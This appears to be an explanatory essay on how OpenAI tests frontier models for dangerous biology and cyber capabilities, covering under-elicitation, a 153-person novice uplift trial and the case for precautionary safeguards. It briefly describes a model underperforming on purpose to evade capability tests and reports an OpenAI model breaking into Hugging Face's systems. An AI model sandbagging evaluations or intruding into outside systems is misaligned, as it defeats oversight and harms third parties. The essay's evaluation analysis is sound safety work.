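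OpenAI doesn't run the automated tests on every model. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, but it covers minor updates only if their capabilities have increased unexpectedly. OpenAI therefore needs some other sign of such an increase before it knows that an update must be tested.

Other developers have similar arrangements. OpenAI notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as it stood at the time. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers with less advanced models, starts with low-cost preliminary tests and sets out further measures for frontier models.

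OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. When it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September, it was still working on a way to codify its newer practices. In that paper, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it, which would add a decision point well before release.

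### When a weak set-up hides an ability

A capability test can miss a dangerous model if the evaluators don't get the best performance out of it, a problem called under-elicitation. To reduce this risk, OpenAI tests models at their most capable settings with the best available scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. It also uses a version of the model that almost never refuses. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because people may later find better ways to use it.

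Suppose a model can answer 60% of a test's questions with a good set-up, and the indicative threshold is 50%. On a 100-question test, it would have a 98% chance of reaching the threshold. If a weak set-up reduced its success rate to 45%, that chance would fall to 18%. Lengthening the test to 1,000 questions would make this worse, because the model would almost never reach 50% with the weak set-up and the evaluators would be more confident in the wrong answer.

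The number of attempts also affects the result. In its hacking tests, OpenAI measures whether a model solves a challenge at least once in 12 attempts. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 72% chance of solving the challenge at least once.

A faulty set-up affected tests of ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, was giving the agent questions from two of its benchmarks when the agent's behaviour apparently changed. The agent stopped running long series of searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and it then scored lower than o3, an older model. SecureBio was testing by hand and noticed the change, but someone who saw only the scores could have concluded that the new product was less capable.

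A model may also underperform on purpose. If OpenAI finds evidence of this, the framework calls for a test method that overcomes it or a cautious upper estimate of the model's real ability. But both responses depend on detecting the underperformance, which is hard if the model underperforms consistently.

### When a benchmark overstates the danger

A high score can also be a false alarm. One cause is contamination, where a model finds the answers online instead of working them out. OpenAI initially reported that o3 scored 43% on questions about correcting faulty laboratory protocols, one percentage point above the median for experts with PhDs. After further work to remove contamination, o3's score fell below that median.

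The choice of comparison also affects how dangerous a model looks. OpenAI compared ChatGPT Agent and several earlier models with human baselines on three tests:

| Test | Human baseline | Models that beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | Average person tested, 40% | All |
| Correcting laboratory protocols | Median expert, 42% | None |
| Correcting laboratory protocols | Consensus of experts, 54% | None |
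| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80th-percentile expert, 63% | All |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | Consensus of experts, 80% | None |

A rule that flagged any model beating at least one of these baselines would have flagged every model, including the much older GPT-4o, while a rule that required a model to beat them all would have flagged none. OpenAI's advisers therefore have to use their judgment, and under the framework they should also consider how sound each test is.

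The deep dives were more informative but still indirect, because no novices took part. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with ChatGPT Agent and gave it an average success rating of about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. They predicted that it would be particularly useful to graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, that beginners would still need practical skills, and that some of the model's errors could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

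SecureBio also asked the agent ten very difficult biology questions that depended on searching the literature. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs. A model with a 15% chance of answering each question correctly would get four or more right about 5% of the time. The chance may be higher for a model no better than o3, because SecureBio chose questions that o3 usually got wrong, and some of those failures may have been bad luck, as with the worst-looking prompts earlier.

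### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers can measure how much a model helps beginners by giving some of them access to it and comparing their results with those of a control group. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which ran from June to August 2025 with 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates.

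The team randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Everyone worked without instruction on five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless, and the assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

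The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62.

Other results were more favourable to the language models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked.

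After seeing how few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated that language models made success 1.42 times as likely on a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and 1.32 times as likely on the core sequence (interval 0.69 to 2.35). Both intervals include 1, which would mean no effect. This analysis was unplanned, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test.

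### What the trial could detect

Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group to complete the core tasks. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference with 90% power. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected, which left the trial with little power to detect smaller but still important effects:

| Internet group | Language-model group | Power of the trial | People needed per group for 90% power |
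|---|---|---|---|
| 18.8% (planned) | 40.4% | 90% | 75 |
| 6.6% (observed) | 12% if models double the odds of success | 36% | about 440 |
| 6.6% (observed) | 17% if models triple the odds | 73% | about 150 |

The power figures come from Hong and colleagues. The last two sample sizes come from the standard formula for comparing two proportions. With five completions in the internet group, the result would have been significant only if at least 13 people with language models had finished.

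If language models had doubled a novice's odds of success, the trial would have had a 64% chance of finding no significant difference. If they had made no difference, that chance would have been about 95%. The ratio of the first chance to the second, called the likelihood ratio, is about 0.67. Someone who had thought a doubling and no effect equally likely, and who learned only that the result was not significant, should still put the chance of a doubling at about 40%. The full data are somewhat stronger evidence against a large effect, because slightly fewer people finished in the group with language models.

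### Why the result does not show that the benchmarks were wrong

Benchmarks and trials also measure different things. A benchmark score shows whether the model can answer questions that experts have written in precise technical language. In the trial, novices had to know what to ask and recognise when an answer was wrong. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and many novices could not correct these mistakes. A high benchmark score can therefore be accurate even when the model is of limited help to beginners.

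Under-elicitation may have affected the trial too. The participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. However, people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped, though more skilled users might get more out of the same models.

The trial is also only a proxy for the real danger. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and some tasks were easier than their real equivalents. They had only eight weeks and worked with models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

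Even a perfect trial of one set of models would provide only one reference label for a benchmark. Researchers would need trials of many high-scoring models to estimate how often high scores are false alarms, and trials of low-scoring models to find misses.

The result is still a reason not to treat benchmark scores as direct measures of danger. In a separate survey, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27% with language models and 12% without. The observed rates were far lower in both groups, and the predicted difference did not appear.

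### Treating a model as dangerous without proof

OpenAI has twice acted before it had firm evidence that a model had reached a danger level. On 17 July 2025 it classified ChatGPT Agent as High in biology but said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Hong and colleagues' trial had been running for three weeks by then, and its results came out seven months later.

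OpenAI said that its earlier models were already close to the High level, and that several small improvements could together put a model above it. Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide such a trend. On a 108-question test, like the one on laboratory protocols, the difference between two models that score around 40% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points if their results are independent. A gain of 4 points from one model to the next could therefore easily be chance, even though five such gains would add up to 20 points.

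The second decision came in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company was following the approach it had taken to biology in 2025. It paused work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements while it continued testing. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded from further tests that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

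In both cases OpenAI reversed the usual burden of proof. This has the same effect as lowering a screen's threshold, with fewer misses and more false alarms. If a developer wants to minimise the expected harm, it should treat a model as dangerous when:

probability that the model is dangerous > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a dangerous model would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should keep its safeguards whenever the probability that the model is dangerous is above 1%. Suppose the developer would consider a model dangerous if it doubled novices' odds of success, and thinks there is a 5% chance that it does. If a small trial with 36% power finds no significant difference, that probability falls only to about 3.4%, so the developer should keep the safeguards. The same result from a trial with 90% power would lower it to about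 0.6%, which would justify removing them.

#### What caution costs

False alarms in biology mainly harm legitimate users. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI said it would train its models to give the general public high-level explanations but withhold practical detail that a novice could misuse. Students and researchers lose that detail too, unless OpenAI approves their institution for fuller access. They may also trigger OpenAI's two-tier biology monitor.

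The precautions in August 2026 also slowed OpenAI's work. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company paused some reinforcement-learning training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Many projects involving Astra or cybersecurity research had to wait until they met the new standard. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI took these measures partly because of the suspicion about Astra and partly in response to an incident in which another of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

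#### The case for and against

The main argument for caution is that a false alarm is easier to undo than a miss, because a developer can loosen safeguards when better evidence arrives but can't reverse an attack. OpenAI argued in 2025 that it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding what safeguards were sufficient. It also acknowledged that its assessments rest on assumptions that are hard to test. If a developer waits for a trial, the model may have been in use for months before the results are ready. If the developer acted only after a statistically significant result, a trial like Hong and colleagues' would miss nearly two-thirds of models that doubled novices' odds of success.

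One objection to the rule is that a developer can almost never rule out danger completely. A developer that applies the rule literally will classify every advanced model as dangerous, and the classification will no longer distinguish between models. Legitimate researchers would then be burdened even when the added risk was small. Hong and colleagues' results make this a realistic concern for the models of mid-2025, since they suggest that any help to novices was modest. But they don't show that classifying ChatGPT Agent as High was a false alarm, because the data are also compatible with a doubling of the success rate.

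The Astra decision is a better example of justified caution, because the later tests supported the initial suspicion and OpenAI had already tightened its controls. However, OpenAI carried out that assessment itself, and one confirmed case doesn't show how often such suspicions are wrong.

Once a developer has safeguards in place, it may also see less need for a costly trial, and a false alarm can then go uncorrected for years. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was investing in laboratory studies with novices while it introduced safeguards, which is the right combination if the studies are large enough. The developer also needs to decide before a trial what result would change the model's classification. The framework's definition of High in biology refers to "meaningful" help but gives no figure. If OpenAI regarded a doubling of a novice's odds as meaningful, and about 7% of novices could complete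 the tasks without a model, it would need a trial with nearly 900 people.
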